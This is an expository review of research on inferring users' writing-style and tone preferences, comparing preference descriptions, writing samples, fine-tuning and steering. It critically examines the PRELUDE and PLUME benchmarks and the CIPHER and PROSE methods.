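# Why formatting and tonal preferences are hard to express in natural language

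## What format, style and tone are, and how they can be conveyed to a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a written request, called a prompt. People use these models to draft emails, summaries and reports, and many care about how the result looks and sounds as well as what it contains. They might want bullet points, the news written as a screenplay, or a colder tone than the model's usual friendly one. Personalisation researchers study how a model can learn and follow such preferences, and much of their work concerns the most obvious method, stating the preference in ordinary language.

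A reviewer asked for an email that is "sharply critical" of a research paper could write one cold sentence saying that the central claim fails without a control group and the paper should not be published. The reviewer could also write, "I looked for the control group. I looked twice," or send two courteous pages that list eleven errors by number and recommend rejection. These emails differ in length, layout and sarcasm, but all three follow the request.

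Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call this underspecification. The prompt omits essential requirements, so several valid but inconsistent outputs are possible. They consider it a smaller problem for someone who wants a single text and can keep asking until a draft is satisfactory. It is much more serious for a developer whose prompt has to work in many situations. Someone who wants an assistant to write all their emails is closer to the developer's position.

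A longer description narrows the range of texts that fit it. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) describes a set of tests in which the phrase "be sharply critical" appears alongside requests for short punchy sentences, parenthetical asides and assertive expressions. Those additions probably rule out a courteous two-page email about a paper, but they still leave open how rude the email should be, and whether the rudeness should be directed at the paper or its authors.

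### Layout rules, genre formats, style and tone

A layout rule is a single visible requirement on a text's structure, such as bullet points, headers or a 200-word limit. Anyone can see whether a text follows the rule, and a short script can often check it too.

A genre format is the overall form of a known kind of text, such as a tweet, a screenplay or a podcast script. Users can name the format instead of listing its rules. For example, someone who asks for a screenplay expects scene headings and speakers' names above their lines, even if they mention neither.

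Linguists have a more careful vocabulary for this. Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* treats its three title terms as perspectives on texts. The genre perspective looks at the conventions that structure a complete text, such as how a letter opens and closes. A genre feature may occur only once, often at the beginning or end. The register perspective looks at features that recur throughout a text and suit the situation in which people use it. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because the participants are addressing each other. News reports also contain pronouns, but fewer. Very few registers have a word or construction that occurs in no other register, so an analyst has to compare proportions. Style also consists of recurring features, but these reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or period rather than the needs of the situation.

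Computer scientists use "style" more loosely. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) points out that research on automatic rewriting counts formality and sentiment as styles, although formality is closer to register and sentiment is arguably a matter of content. In practice, the definition often depends on the data. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an overview of that research, defines style by the labels attached to particular collections of text. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) notes that most work on style avoids a rigorous definition and adopts whatever suits the problem at hand. The broad sense is more useful here, so "style" below means the manner of expression as opposed to the subject matter, and includes preferences for archaic language, similes or long flowing sentences.

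A tonal preference concerns the attitude or feeling a text conveys, such as sarcasm, warmth or harshness. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a study on detecting machine-written peer reviews, treats critical tone and the ordering of arguments as features of style at the level of the whole discourse, and vocabulary and sentence length as lower-level features. It claims that features of style can change without fundamentally altering the core meaning. This is doubtful for sharp criticism, because a reviewer who makes a mild report harsh will usually end up asserting something different about the paper.

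Tone is also hard to trace to particular words. "The authors have evidently not read their own appendix" is harsh, though none of its individual words are. Some of the rewriting research that *Text Style Transfer* covers nevertheless assumes that each token (a word or piece of a word) carries either style or content, never both. The 2017 survey better describes style as a feature of the whole text, even though it depends on local choices.

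The categories overlap. A tweet, for example, is a form with a length limit and a convention of hashtags, but a request for one also calls for an informal, punchy manner. Biber and Conrad's scheme allows for this, because an analyst can look at the same text from more than one perspective. The wording of the tests blurs the categories further. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ask for writing "in the style of" a tweet, a screenplay, a podcast or a children's book, though readers probably recognise a children's book more by its manner than by its layout. The sections below count a tweet as a genre format, but any result about tweets may be partly due to tone.

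### Describing, showing, and changing the model

Researchers distinguished two kinds of control over style before large language models existed. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) describes explicit control, in which a user sets parameters that constrain the system's choices, and implicit control, in which the system imitates a document or a corpus. Prompts have since made both much easier, because a user can describe the style in plain sentences instead of setting parameters, and can paste in a few examples instead of supplying a corpus.

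A preference description is a short text in ordinary language that tells the model how a user wants something written. Descriptions are easy to use. The four preferences behind the critical review fit into about 120 characters, and the user can read them, delete the one about parenthetical asides and keep the rest. Keeping the preferences separate makes this easier. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same research, splits compound descriptions into parts because one wrong part could otherwise cause the system to discard the useful ones too. The main drawback of a description is the effort of finding the words.

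People who can't describe a way of writing can often produce an example of it. A writing sample is a text the user wrote, from which a model is meant to learn the user's preferences. In-context learning means putting such examples into the prompt so that the model imitates them, without training or a stated rule. For instance, Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, put the five most recent summaries into the prompt, each in its original and edited versions, and left the model to infer the pattern.

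The samples have to exist first, and they take up space in every prompt. In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' tests, they averaged more than 6,000 characters, compared with about 120 for the description. The user can read them but cannot see which of their features the model has picked up, and can correct a single habit only by rewriting or replacing the samples.

A model can also turn samples into a description. In a second method that Gröner and Chiou tried, the model keeps a list of preferences, which starts empty. After each edit, it infers what the change implies and merges the result into the list. The user can read and correct the list without having to write it. However, the model can infer the wrong preference, and this seems to be more of a problem for some preferences than others. In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' experiments, samples worked better for formats such as a tweet, and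 inferred descriptions worked better for tones such as sharp criticism.

The remaining option is to change the model, or at least its internal workings. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a person's texts or choices, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. This takes many samples and a lot of computation. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, add that users cannot inspect preferences stored this way, or correct them when the model has learned the wrong thing. Their method tries to translate the learned preferences into plain statements that people can edit.

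Steering leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model is generating text. A steering vector is a direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes for each token. To make one, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, collect responses that show a trait and responses that lack it, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

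*v* = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

They then add α*v* to the activations at a chosen layer of the model. The user adjusts α, which sets the strength, instead of editing text. A few hundred machine-generated examples can be enough, and the model needs no training. But the method needs direct access to the activations, which is why Subbiah and colleagues work with small open models, and too large an α makes the output incoherent.

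Steering still depends partly on words. Subbiah and colleagues obtain their contrasting responses by instructing a model, in ordinary language, to show the trait or avoid it. The resulting vector might help when a model responds too weakly to a description, but it offers little to a user who has no description, unless that user can supply contrasting samples instead.

### Four places where a description can fail

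A personalised email may score badly on a test for sharp criticism for any of four reasons. The user may not have found the words for the kind of harshness they wanted. A model may have inferred the wrong description from samples. The description may have been right, but the model may not have followed it. Or the email may be perfectly good, but the test may have failed to detect the harshness. A better questionnaire might help with the first problem but would not fix a faulty test. The following sections sort their evidence by these four failures.

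A personal voice is probably the hardest to put into words. Genre formats have names, and everyday language has plenty of adjectives for tone, even if "critical" is a broad one, but there is no ready label for a person's own way of writing. Yang and Carpuat describe users who feel that a text "sounds like me" but struggle to explain why in technical terms, and they expect non-native speakers to find this particularly difficult.

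Inference from samples has a different problem, which is that one sample can fit several preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown over Penn State. The student probably likes small classes and the liberal arts, and probably doesn't care that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet, but the choice alone doesn't rule out an alphabetical preference. Similarly, a single harsh email about a bad paper may reflect a taste for harshness or just the quality of the paper.

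Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, use the term "operational semantics" for how a model's output actually changes when a prompt includes a given phrase. This change can differ from what people expect in two ways. An unexpected side effect is a change the user didn't ask for, as when a request for something light-hearted produces an insult. An inadequate update is a missing change, as when the user asks for a thorough text and the result is no more detailed than before. A model asked to be "sharply critical" could plausibly fail in either way, by abusing the authors or by politely noting that a few points need clarification.

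Layout rules are the easiest to measure. Yang, Shi and colleagues check some requirements with a script and leave others to a language model. Simple comparisons of wording can fail badly even when the form is as conspicuous as a haiku. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise an article about hot dogs twice as a haiku and once as a short sentence. They then compared the summaries by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The distance was 17 between the two haikus but 16 between one of them and the sentence, so by this measure that haiku was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku.

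A model judge, which is a language model that scores how strongly a text shows a given trait, avoids this mistake. In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' version, the judge receives the text and one preference and chooses among five verdicts, from "clearly exhibits" to "clearly contradicts". In the hot dog example, it gave both haikus the top score and the sentence the bottom one. Tone is harder to judge, because the judge may misunderstand it in the same way as the model that wrote the text. Jones and colleagues suggest that a model might accept dishonest text as enthusiastic, and so reward a side effect that the user would object to.

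Many of the experiments also replace the user with a simulated one, a language model instructed to write as a person with fixed, known preferences. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, and it lets researchers score an inferred description against the known preferences. Gröner and Chiou question how well the results carry over to real writers. Simulated users may lack the variability, biases and motivations of people, and they may introduce biases of their own, such as sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Even with better models, these tests could not show how often a real person would fail to find the right words, because a simulated user's preferences are already written in its prompt, in phrases such as "be sharply critical".

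## The PRELUDE and PLUME tests of learning a user's writing preferences

People often correct a writing assistant's drafts by hand instead of explaining what was wrong with them. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) treated these corrections as information about what the user wants that takes no extra work from the user to provide. They assumed that ordinary language can describe the preference behind the edits, even if the user has never described it, and that a model can infer that description from the edits. The later experiments on format and tone built on their test, PRELUDE.

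Because the user in PRELUDE is simulated, the test measures only whether a model can infer a description of the user's preferences and follow it, not how hard it is for a person to put those preferences into words.

### Learning from edits in PRELUDE

PRELUDE has two tasks, summarising a document and writing an email from notes. In each task the model works through 200 documents in mixed order. The documents to summarise come from five sources: news articles, Reddit posts, Wikipedia pages, abstracts of research papers and film reviews. The notes for the emails come from four: personal problems, peer reviews, tweets about papers and summaries of papers. The user wants something different for each source, but the model is never told which source a document came from. Summaries of Wikipedia pages, for example, should be brief bullet points with a parallel structure, like study notes, while news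 articles should become playful stories for young children.

GPT-4 plays the user in two stages. It first judges whether the draft suits someone with the stated preference, then rewrites the draft only if it doesn't. Gao and colleagues added the first stage because GPT-4 always changed something when they simply asked it to edit, even if the draft already met the preference.

The score is the total amount of editing over all 200 documents:

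total cost = Σ *d*(draft, edited draft)

Here *d* is the edit distance, counted in tokens. A draft that the user accepts costs nothing.

Gao and colleagues also proposed a method for keeping this cost down, which they named CIPHER. It handles each document as follows:

1. A small language model converts the document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. CIPHER compares this vector with those of earlier documents and retrieves the preference descriptions that it stored with the closest ones. The experiments used either one or five.
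3. If there are several descriptions, GPT-4 merges them into one short phrase.
4. GPT-4 writes the summary or email with this description in its prompt.
5. The user accepts the draft or edits it.
6. If the edit distance is above a set tolerance, GPT-4 compares the two versions and infers a new description that explains the changes. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it has just used. Asking GPT-4 to explain an edit that never happened would lead it to conclude that the user has no preferences.
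7. CIPHER stores the description with the document's vector.

The store is empty at first, so the first draft follows no description. By the 124th document, CIPHER's learned description for a Wikipedia page was "Concise and factual writing style, bullet-point formatting", which is close to the user's actual preference. For film reviews, the user wanted a question-and-answer format. CIPHER had learned only "straightforward, clear, and concise" by the 12th document, but it had learned the format by the 123rd.

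The total edit distances below are for the best version of each method:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No-preference baseline | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| In-context learning from past edits | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True-preference baseline | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. It used about 300,000 tokens in total for the summaries, compared with about 800,000 for in-context learning.

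In the last row, GPT-4 was given the true preference in words, and its summaries needed about a fifth of the editing that CIPHER's did. GPT-4 therefore had fairly little trouble following the descriptions, and most of the editing of CIPHER's summaries was needed because its descriptions were wrong or incomplete.

Gao and colleagues found that most failures arose in the inference step. The inferred descriptions were often correct but incomplete. GPT-4 would infer "concise" but miss "short sentences", or miss the second-person narration that the user wanted in summaries of Reddit posts. When the user wanted a question-and-answer format, it sometimes inferred only that the user liked a consistent format. Merging descriptions made them vaguer still. If one stored description mentioned a second-person narrative and another just a narrative, the merged version often dropped the second person.

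CIPHER's own prompt probably contributed to this. It instructed GPT-4 to give a short phrase and to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used", which is odd when the aim is to capture one user's particular preferences.

The email result is also less impressive than it looks. Only about 26% of the cases that CIPHER retrieved for emails came from the right source, compared with 25% for picking at random among the four sources. In the version that required the least editing, CIPHER's description was closest to the right source's preference only 36% of the time. Much of the 73% reduction in editing probably came from descriptions that suited several kinds of email.

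In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) used PRELUDE's tasks but fine-tuned a small model on up to 20,000 edits instead of writing a description of the user's preferences. A Qwen model simulated the user. The researchers compared training on edits from a "strong" user, who corrects a draft for every preference, and a "weak" user, who corrects it for only some of them each time. In the summary task, the best single fine-tuned model lowered the edit distance per token of draft from 0.95 to 0.21 after training on the strong user's edits, and from 0.94 to 0.36 after training on the weak user's. The model sometimes got the format wrong, giving questions and answers to a user who wanted an inquisitive text with foreshadowing and emojis, and plain paragraphs to a user who wanted questions and answers.

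### Why Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues rebuilt the test

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues wanted to test their own inference method, PROSE, and found faults in PRELUDE's preferences, its editing procedure and its score.

Some of the preferences hardly affect the text. "Skillful foreshadowing" is too vague to define, particularly for the summary of a research abstract, and "clear" describes what a model produces anyway. Other preferences recur across sources. "Short", "brief" or "concise" appears in four of the five sets for summaries, so a model can do well for one source with a description it learned from another. The sets also vary in size, from three preferences for film reviews to six for news articles.

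When preferences match a model's default behaviour, it is hard to tell good methods from bad ones. In the 2024 version of their work, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues scored PRELUDE's emails from -2 to +2 for how well they matched the user's true preferences. GPT-4o averaged 0.89 with no information about the user and 1.51 when given the true preferences in words, so even a perfect inference method could gain only about 0.6 points. In the replacement test, the same two conditions scored -1.07 and 1.84, a gap of about 2.9 points.

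The editing procedure has other problems. The yes-or-no question treats a draft that satisfies 65% of the user's preferences the same as one that satisfies all of them, if the user accepts both. Neither draft is penalized, so the model gets no signal to improve. Worse, the draft influences the person who edits it.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues illustrate this with another summary of the encyclopedia article about hot dogs. They suppose that the model has wrongly inferred a preference for questions and answers, so it writes four questions with a short answer under each. The simulated user's preference is for a "style targeted to young children". The simulated user rejects the draft and edits it thoroughly, calling the hot dog "a yummy snack" and the toppings "fun stuff", but keeps all four questions, slightly reworded. When the simulated user summarises the article from scratch, it writes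 two ordinary paragraphs with no questions.

Learning from the edited version would reinforce the model's mistake. The example also suggests that edits may be a worse guide to format than to tone, since the user changed the vocabulary but kept the structure. However, this is only one example, and a language model did the editing. People may edit differently, and the evidence is mixed. Many of Gröner and Chiou's participants cut sentences without rewording the rest, whereas in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) people's edits moved the drafts towards their own unassisted style.

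### What edit distance misses

The third fault is in the score. If edit distance measures good writing, a model with a better description of the user should need fewer edits. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues checked this by giving models every possible subset of a user's true preferences, from none of them to the full set. They then calculated the correlation between the quality of the description and the quality of the text:

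ρ = Cov(*P*, *G*) / (σ<sub>*P*</sub> σ<sub>*G*</sub>)

*P* is the quality of the description, *G* is the quality of the text, and each σ is a standard deviation. A correlation of 1 or -1 means that the two have an exact linear relationship, and 0 means that they have none. For edit distance, a good result would be close to -1 because lower distances are better.

PRELUDE's own measures of the description and the text had a correlation of -0.43, which shrank to -0.09 when the user wrote each text from scratch instead of editing the draft. Edit distance apparently worked as well as it did because the editor kept much of the draft's wording. The hot dog summary shows the same influence of the draft on the editor.

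The two hot dog haikus show the problem with two writers starting separately. One begins "A sausage in bun" and the other "Grilled or steamed sausage". Each is about 20 tokens long and they share few words, so turning one into the other means changing nearly every token. The plain sentence begins "A hot dog is a sausage in a bun", which contains every word of the first haiku's opening line in the same order. That is probably why the first haiku is 16 changes away from the sentence but 17 from the other haiku.

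Suppose the user had written the first haiku. A model that inferred "use a haiku" and wrote the second one would have a slightly larger edit distance than a model that missed the haiku and wrote the sentence. Dividing by length doesn't help, as the distances become 0.85 for the haiku and 0.76 for the sentence. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of a language model's internal representations of their words, rates the two haikus as more similar, but only by 0.27 to 0.20. The model judge separates the haikus from the sentence by the full four points of its scale.

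### PLUME's nine users

PLUME, the replacement test, keeps PRELUDE's two tasks and nine document sources but treats each source as a separate user whom the model can identify, so the model no longer has to infer which set of preferences applies. The user and the model each write a summary or email from the same document, rather than the user editing the model's draft. The model then compares the two texts and updates the preferences it has inferred for that user. It gets five documents per user.

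Each user has exactly four preferences, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tried to choose ones that a model would not satisfy by default. They also tried to avoid overlaps, such as old-timey radio with archaic language, and contradictions, such as emojis with a formal tone. The preferences within each task follow a common pattern, so they fit into columns:

| Task and source | Structure or attitude | Include | Use | Write |
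|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: news articles | step-by-step structure | a simile | ampersands instead of "and" | in the style of a children's book |
| Summary: forum posts | headers and sub-headers | rhetorical questions | capitals for emphasis | in the style of a tweet |
| Summary: encyclopedia pages | rhyming structure | modern slang | semicolons where possible | in the style of a screenplay |
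| Summary: paper abstracts | questions and answers | personifications | archaic language | in the style of a podcast |
| Summary: film reviews | stream of consciousness | onomatopoeias | imagery | in the style of old-timey radio |
| Email: personal problems | intensely emotional | alliterations | a formal tone | in the second person |
| Email: peer reviews | sharply critical | several short, punchy sentences | parenthetical asides | with assertive expressions |
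| Email: tweets about papers | blatantly sarcastic | hyperboles | an informal tone | in the third person |
| Email: paper summaries | highly inquisitive | several long, flowing sentences | emojis | with conditional expressions |

Some of these combinations are still awkward. A tweet has little room for headers and sub-headers, and it is unclear how an email can be both intensely emotional and formal. The users are also unrealistic, since hardly anyone wants encyclopedia articles written as rhyming screenplays full of slang. But such unusual preferences are useful in a test, because a model is very unlikely to match them by accident.

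### The preference match score

PLUME grades each text with the preference match score, which the papers call PPCM, for "per preference-component match". The judge, GPT-4o, gives a verdict on each of the user's true preferences in turn. Its five possible verdicts are worth from -2 to +2, and the score is the average:

PPCM(*y*, *P*) = (1/|*P*|) Σ<sub>*p* ∈ *P*</sub> *J*(*y*, *p*)

Here *y* is the text, *P* is the set of true preferences, and *J*(*y*, *p*) is the judge's rating of the text for preference *p*. The number of preferences, |*P*|, is always four in PLUME.

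GPT-4o also rates each inferred description from 0 to 4 for its similarity to the true one. In the experiment with subsets of preferences, these ratings correlated at 0.73 with the preference match score and at -0.11 with edit distance. The correlation with the preference match score was slightly higher for emails (0.79) than for summaries (0.71).

These figures are a good reason to prefer the new score, but they don't fully validate it. The descriptions in that experiment were subsets of the true preferences, so a better description was one with more of the right phrases. The length of the description predicted the score almost as well, with a correlation of 0.71. An inferred description can be long and wrong, but the experiment included none like that. Subbiah and colleagues, who reuse PLUME's users and score in their work on steering, describe the score as correlating well with human judgments,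 but the 2025 paper supports this only indirectly. Sixteen people chose between texts from different methods, which can confirm that one method beats another but doesn't show that people would give a particular email the same rating as GPT-4o.

The average can also hide a failure on one preference. An email for the peer-review user might have short sentences, parenthetical asides and assertive expressions, but be courteous throughout. If the judge gives it +2 for each of those three features and -2 for sharp criticism, its score is (2 + 2 + 2 - 2)/4 = 1, which looks respectable even though the email has none of the tone the user wanted. Similarly, a good score for the forum-post user might come more from capitals and rhetorical questions than from the tweet format. A score for a whole set of preferences is therefore weaker evidence about a single format or tone than the phrase "sharply critical"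 in a chart label might suggest.

The judge does not see the source document, and the score does not depend on accuracy, so a summary with half its facts invented could still get full marks. The judge also rarely penalizes unwanted additions unless they contradict one of the four preferences. Someone who asked for a tweet might hate a text full of hashtags, but the judge would probably rate it as very tweet-like.

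### Limits of the design

GPT-4o is both the simulated user and the judge, so any peculiarity in how it interprets "sharply critical" affects both the samples and the scores. In some experiments it also infers the preferences. The true-preference baseline then uses the same model, instructions and four preferences as the simulated user, so a high score partly measures GPT-4o's consistency with itself. A model from another company might lose points even if it interpreted "sharply critical" in a way that most readers would accept.

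The prompts also encourage exaggeration. The simulated user and any model that works from a description are both told to "Adapt your writing to heavily emphasize the provided preferences". The resulting samples are probably much easier to learn from than a real person's emails, in which sarcasm might turn up in one sentence out of ten. The scoring doesn't correct for this, because any text that clearly shows the preference gets the highest rating. An email with far too much sarcasm can therefore score as well as one with the right amount.

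The most serious limit on the comparison between format and tone is that, as the table shows, the two kinds of preference occur in different tasks. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues note that every summary user has a preference about format or structure. All five ask for a particular structure and for the style of a known form, such as a children's book or a radio broadcast. No email user asks for either. The four explicit attitudes, including intense emotion and sarcasm, occur only in emails. If inferred descriptions do worse than samples on summaries and better on emails, the reason might be that formats are harder to describe than tones, or that the two tasks differ in some other way. For example, emails already have a writer and a recipient, so the writer can express an attitude toward someone.

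Comparing users within one task avoids part of this problem, but each set of preferences is still tied to one kind of document. Sharp criticism appears only with notes from peer reviews, where there is usually something to criticise, and the tweet only with forum posts, which are already informal. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues encourage other researchers to run PLUME with different preferences. Swapping preferences between tasks would help to separate the explanations. For instance, researchers could ask for a sharply critical summary of a news article, or an email about a personal problem written as a screenplay.

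## How PROSE infers a description, and how four models compare

In PROSE, the method that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested on PLUME, the model writes a text from its description of the user's preferences. If the text differs from the user's, the model revises the description and writes again. CIPHER gave GPT-4 no way to check what its descriptions had left out. *PREDICT*, the first version of PROSE from October 2024, works similarly with slightly different settings.

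### The steps of PROSE

Each time the user writes a text, PROSE goes through these steps:

1. It retrieves up to three of the user's earlier samples, along with the preferences that it inferred from them.
2. The model merges those preferences into one description. The prompt tells it to remove overlaps but to keep the original level of detail.
3. The model writes a draft from the description, if it has one yet.
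4. The model compares its draft with the user's text and revises the description to explain the differences. The prompt asks for as few changes as possible and tells the model not to "qualify, dilute, or soften existing preferences".
5. The model writes a new draft from the revised description and returns to step 4. The loop ends when the draft matches the user's text exactly, when the description stops changing, or after five rounds.
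6. The model splits every version of the description into components, such as "use emojis".
7. The model rates how strongly each retrieved sample confirms each component, from -2 to +2. PROSE deletes any component whose average rating is below a threshold.
8. PROSE stores the remaining components with the user's text.

Two writers working separately are very unlikely to produce an exact match, so the loop probably ends in one of the other two ways.

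The check in step 7 amounts to keeping a component *c* only if

(1/*n*) Σ *r*(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>, *c*) ≥ *v*

where *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>*n*</sub> are the retrieved samples, *r* is the model's rating and *v* is the threshold. Suppose one sample strongly confirms "use hashtags" and two are neutral. The average is 2/3, so the component survives a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.75. A component on which every sample is neutral fails any threshold above zero.

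Step 6 uses every version of the description, so a preference that the model added in the first round and removed in the third goes back into the pool. Only the check against earlier samples can then remove it.

One of PLUME's simulated users, for example, wants questions and answers, personifications, archaic language and the style of a podcast. After one round, the inferred description listed archaic language and "a poetic and narrative style". The phrase "podcast or broadcast format" appeared in the second round and "personified metaphors" in the fourth. By the fifth round, the description also included "conclude with harmony and enlightenment", which sounds like a feature of one particular text. The question-and-answer structure never appeared, and the closest phrase was "frequent rhetorical questions".

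### What the 33% improvement means

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. In each run, one of these models both inferred the preferences and wrote the texts, while GPT-4o acted as the user and judge. For in-context learning, the model received as many earlier samples as PROSE retrieves, each with its source document.

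These are the preference match scores, averaged over the four models and both tasks:

| Method | Score | Position between the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| No-preference baseline | -1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER | 0.14 | 40% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| In-context learning | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE combined with samples | 1.49 | 88% |
| True-preference baseline | 1.83 | 100% |

The last column uses the paper's percentile scale, which puts the no-preference baseline at 0% and the true-preference baseline at 100%:

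position = (score + 1.00) / (1.83 + 1.00)

CIPHER closes 40% (1.14/2.83) of the gap that a perfect description would close, and PROSE closes 73% (2.07/2.83). The paper's abstract reports that PROSE improves on CIPHER by 33%, which is the difference between these figures in percentage points, not a relative increase in score. Showing the model the samples closes 84% of the gap.

About two thirds of PROSE's 33-point lead over CIPHER comes from better prompts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran a version of PROSE that used their rewritten prompts but kept CIPHER's procedure of one round of inference with no checking. This version scored 0.74, 21 points above CIPHER. The new loop and the checks added the remaining 12.

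The length of the descriptions probably explains some of this. With GPT-4o, CIPHER's descriptions averaged 60 to 70 characters, about half as long as the true preferences, so they had little room for four separate requests. The rewritten prompts produced descriptions of more than 300 characters.

The improvement also depends on the model. *PREDICT* reported a gain of 41 points over CIPHER using GPT-4o. PROSE's scores with GPT-4o show a similar gain, about 43 points, but the smaller models bring the average down to 33.

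### Four models on summaries and emails

Results differ greatly between the models, which the averages don't show. The table lists the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 74 for the small Qwen model to 89 for GPT-4o. "Samples" means in-context learning, and "True" means the true-preference baseline.

| Model | Summaries: PROSE | Summaries: samples | Summaries: true | Emails: PROSE | Emails: samples | Emails: true |
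|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 1.42 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 1.41 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.91 | 1.33 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.99 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4o | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.69 | 1.55 | 1.40 | 1.97 |

With the 7B model, samples work far better than inferred descriptions on both tasks. With the larger Qwen model, the two work equally well on emails. With GPT-4o, inferred descriptions work better on emails, but samples are still slightly better on summaries.

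That last lead is only 0.09, with standard errors over five runs of 0.07 for PROSE and 0.09 for samples, so it is weak evidence. The email result is stronger evidence, with a difference of 0.15 and standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. The case that GPT-4o describes formats badly therefore depends more on the results for individual users, such as the one who wants a tweet, than on the average for summaries.

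The ceiling is also lower for summaries, where GPT-4o scored only 1.69 even with the true preferences, compared with 1.97 on emails. On the percentile scale, its inferred descriptions reached about 80% on summaries and 85% on emails, while samples reached 84% and 80%. The order is the same as before, but the two tasks are much closer than in the raw scores of 1.15 and 1.55.

### Inferring a description and following one

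All four models did about equally well when they received the true preferences in words, and the 7B model scored slightly higher than the others on summaries. The 7B model can evidently follow a short, correct description, so its low PROSE scores must come mostly from the descriptions it inferred. GPT-4o's similarity ratings fit this explanation, averaging about 0.9 out of 4 for the 7B model's descriptions and about 1.9 for GPT-4o's.

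The weaker models also wrote longer descriptions. GPT-4o's final descriptions averaged about 450 characters for summaries and 530 for emails, while the other three models' averaged roughly 580 to 880, about five to seven times the length of the true preferences. A long list of partly correct requests may be harder to follow than four clear ones, so part of the small model's trouble could still come from following its descriptions.

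Giving one model a description that another has inferred would separate the two problems. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) did this with choices between lotteries. They asked 267 people to make 13 choices, then had models predict what the same people would choose in 13 similar cases. GPT-5.4 predicted 71% correctly using descriptions it had inferred itself, and 74% using descriptions inferred by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 could evidently follow better descriptions than it had produced.

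The differences are small, since Claude got 65% right with no information about the person. A person's attitude to risk is also probably simpler to describe than their way of writing. But the same swap would be easy to run on PLUME, for example by having the 7B model write from GPT-4o's descriptions.

Difficulty in inferring formats may not fully explain the summary results. GPT-4o rated its own descriptions 1.98 out of 4 for summaries and 1.83 for emails, with higher ratings meaning closer to the true preferences. If formats were harder to infer, the summary descriptions should have received lower ratings than the email ones. However, the rating covers all four preferences together, so a description could miss the screenplay format but get the slang and semicolons right.

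### What happens with a more capable model

A better model seems to help more with inferring descriptions than with imitating samples. PROSE's score on summaries was 0.59 higher with GPT-4o than with the 7B model, while the score for imitating samples was 0.18 lower. *PREDICT* found the same pattern for PROSE's first version with a partly different set of models that included two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. This makes sense because a model can imitate samples without having to describe what it is imitating.

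If this trend continues, inferred descriptions would also come out ahead on summaries with a model somewhat better than GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. But a trend over four models is weak evidence, and GPT-4o may have an advantage in recognising the instructions behind the samples because it wrote them. It shows no such advantage in its scores for imitating samples or following true preferences, but neither task requires guessing an instruction from a text.

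Rerunning the experiment with current models could settle this, particularly if a different model played the user and the judge. This should be fairly straightforward, since Apple's *PROSE* repository has the code and the five random seeds.

### Using the description and the samples together

Combining PROSE with samples gives the best average. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 9% over samples alone, which is the result for GPT-4o. Across the four models, the gain averages only about 4 points and comes entirely from emails.

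On emails, adding the inferred description to the examples in the prompt helped every model. Even the 7B model improved from 1.41 to 1.52, though its descriptions did poorly by themselves. On summaries, the 7B model dropped from 1.42 to 1.23, GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen model lost a little, and only GPT-4o improved, from 1.24 to 1.46. A bad description of a format can apparently make a model's output worse even when the prompt also contains good examples.

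Samples were also much less useful on PRELUDE. With GPT-4o's summaries, in-context learning scored -0.71, barely above the no-preference baseline's -0.74, while PROSE reached 1.18. PRELUDE's summary preferences also include formats, so a lack of format preferences can't explain the result. But its examples are edited drafts, which may keep too much of the model's default form to be worth imitating. The advantage samples had on PLUME may not carry over to a product that learns from corrections.

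### What each part of PROSE contributes

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues removed parts of the loop to see how much each one mattered. These are the averages over the four models:

| What the model does when inferring preferences | Score |
|---|---|
| Reads only the user's text | 0.65 |
| Also compares it with one draft | 0.76 |
| Revises the description several times, using the same draft | 0.98 |
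| Writes a new draft after each revision (full PROSE) | 1.07 |

Together, these changes add about 15 points on the percentile scale. The largest gain comes from revising the description several times, even when the draft stays the same. Writing new drafts adds only 3 points.

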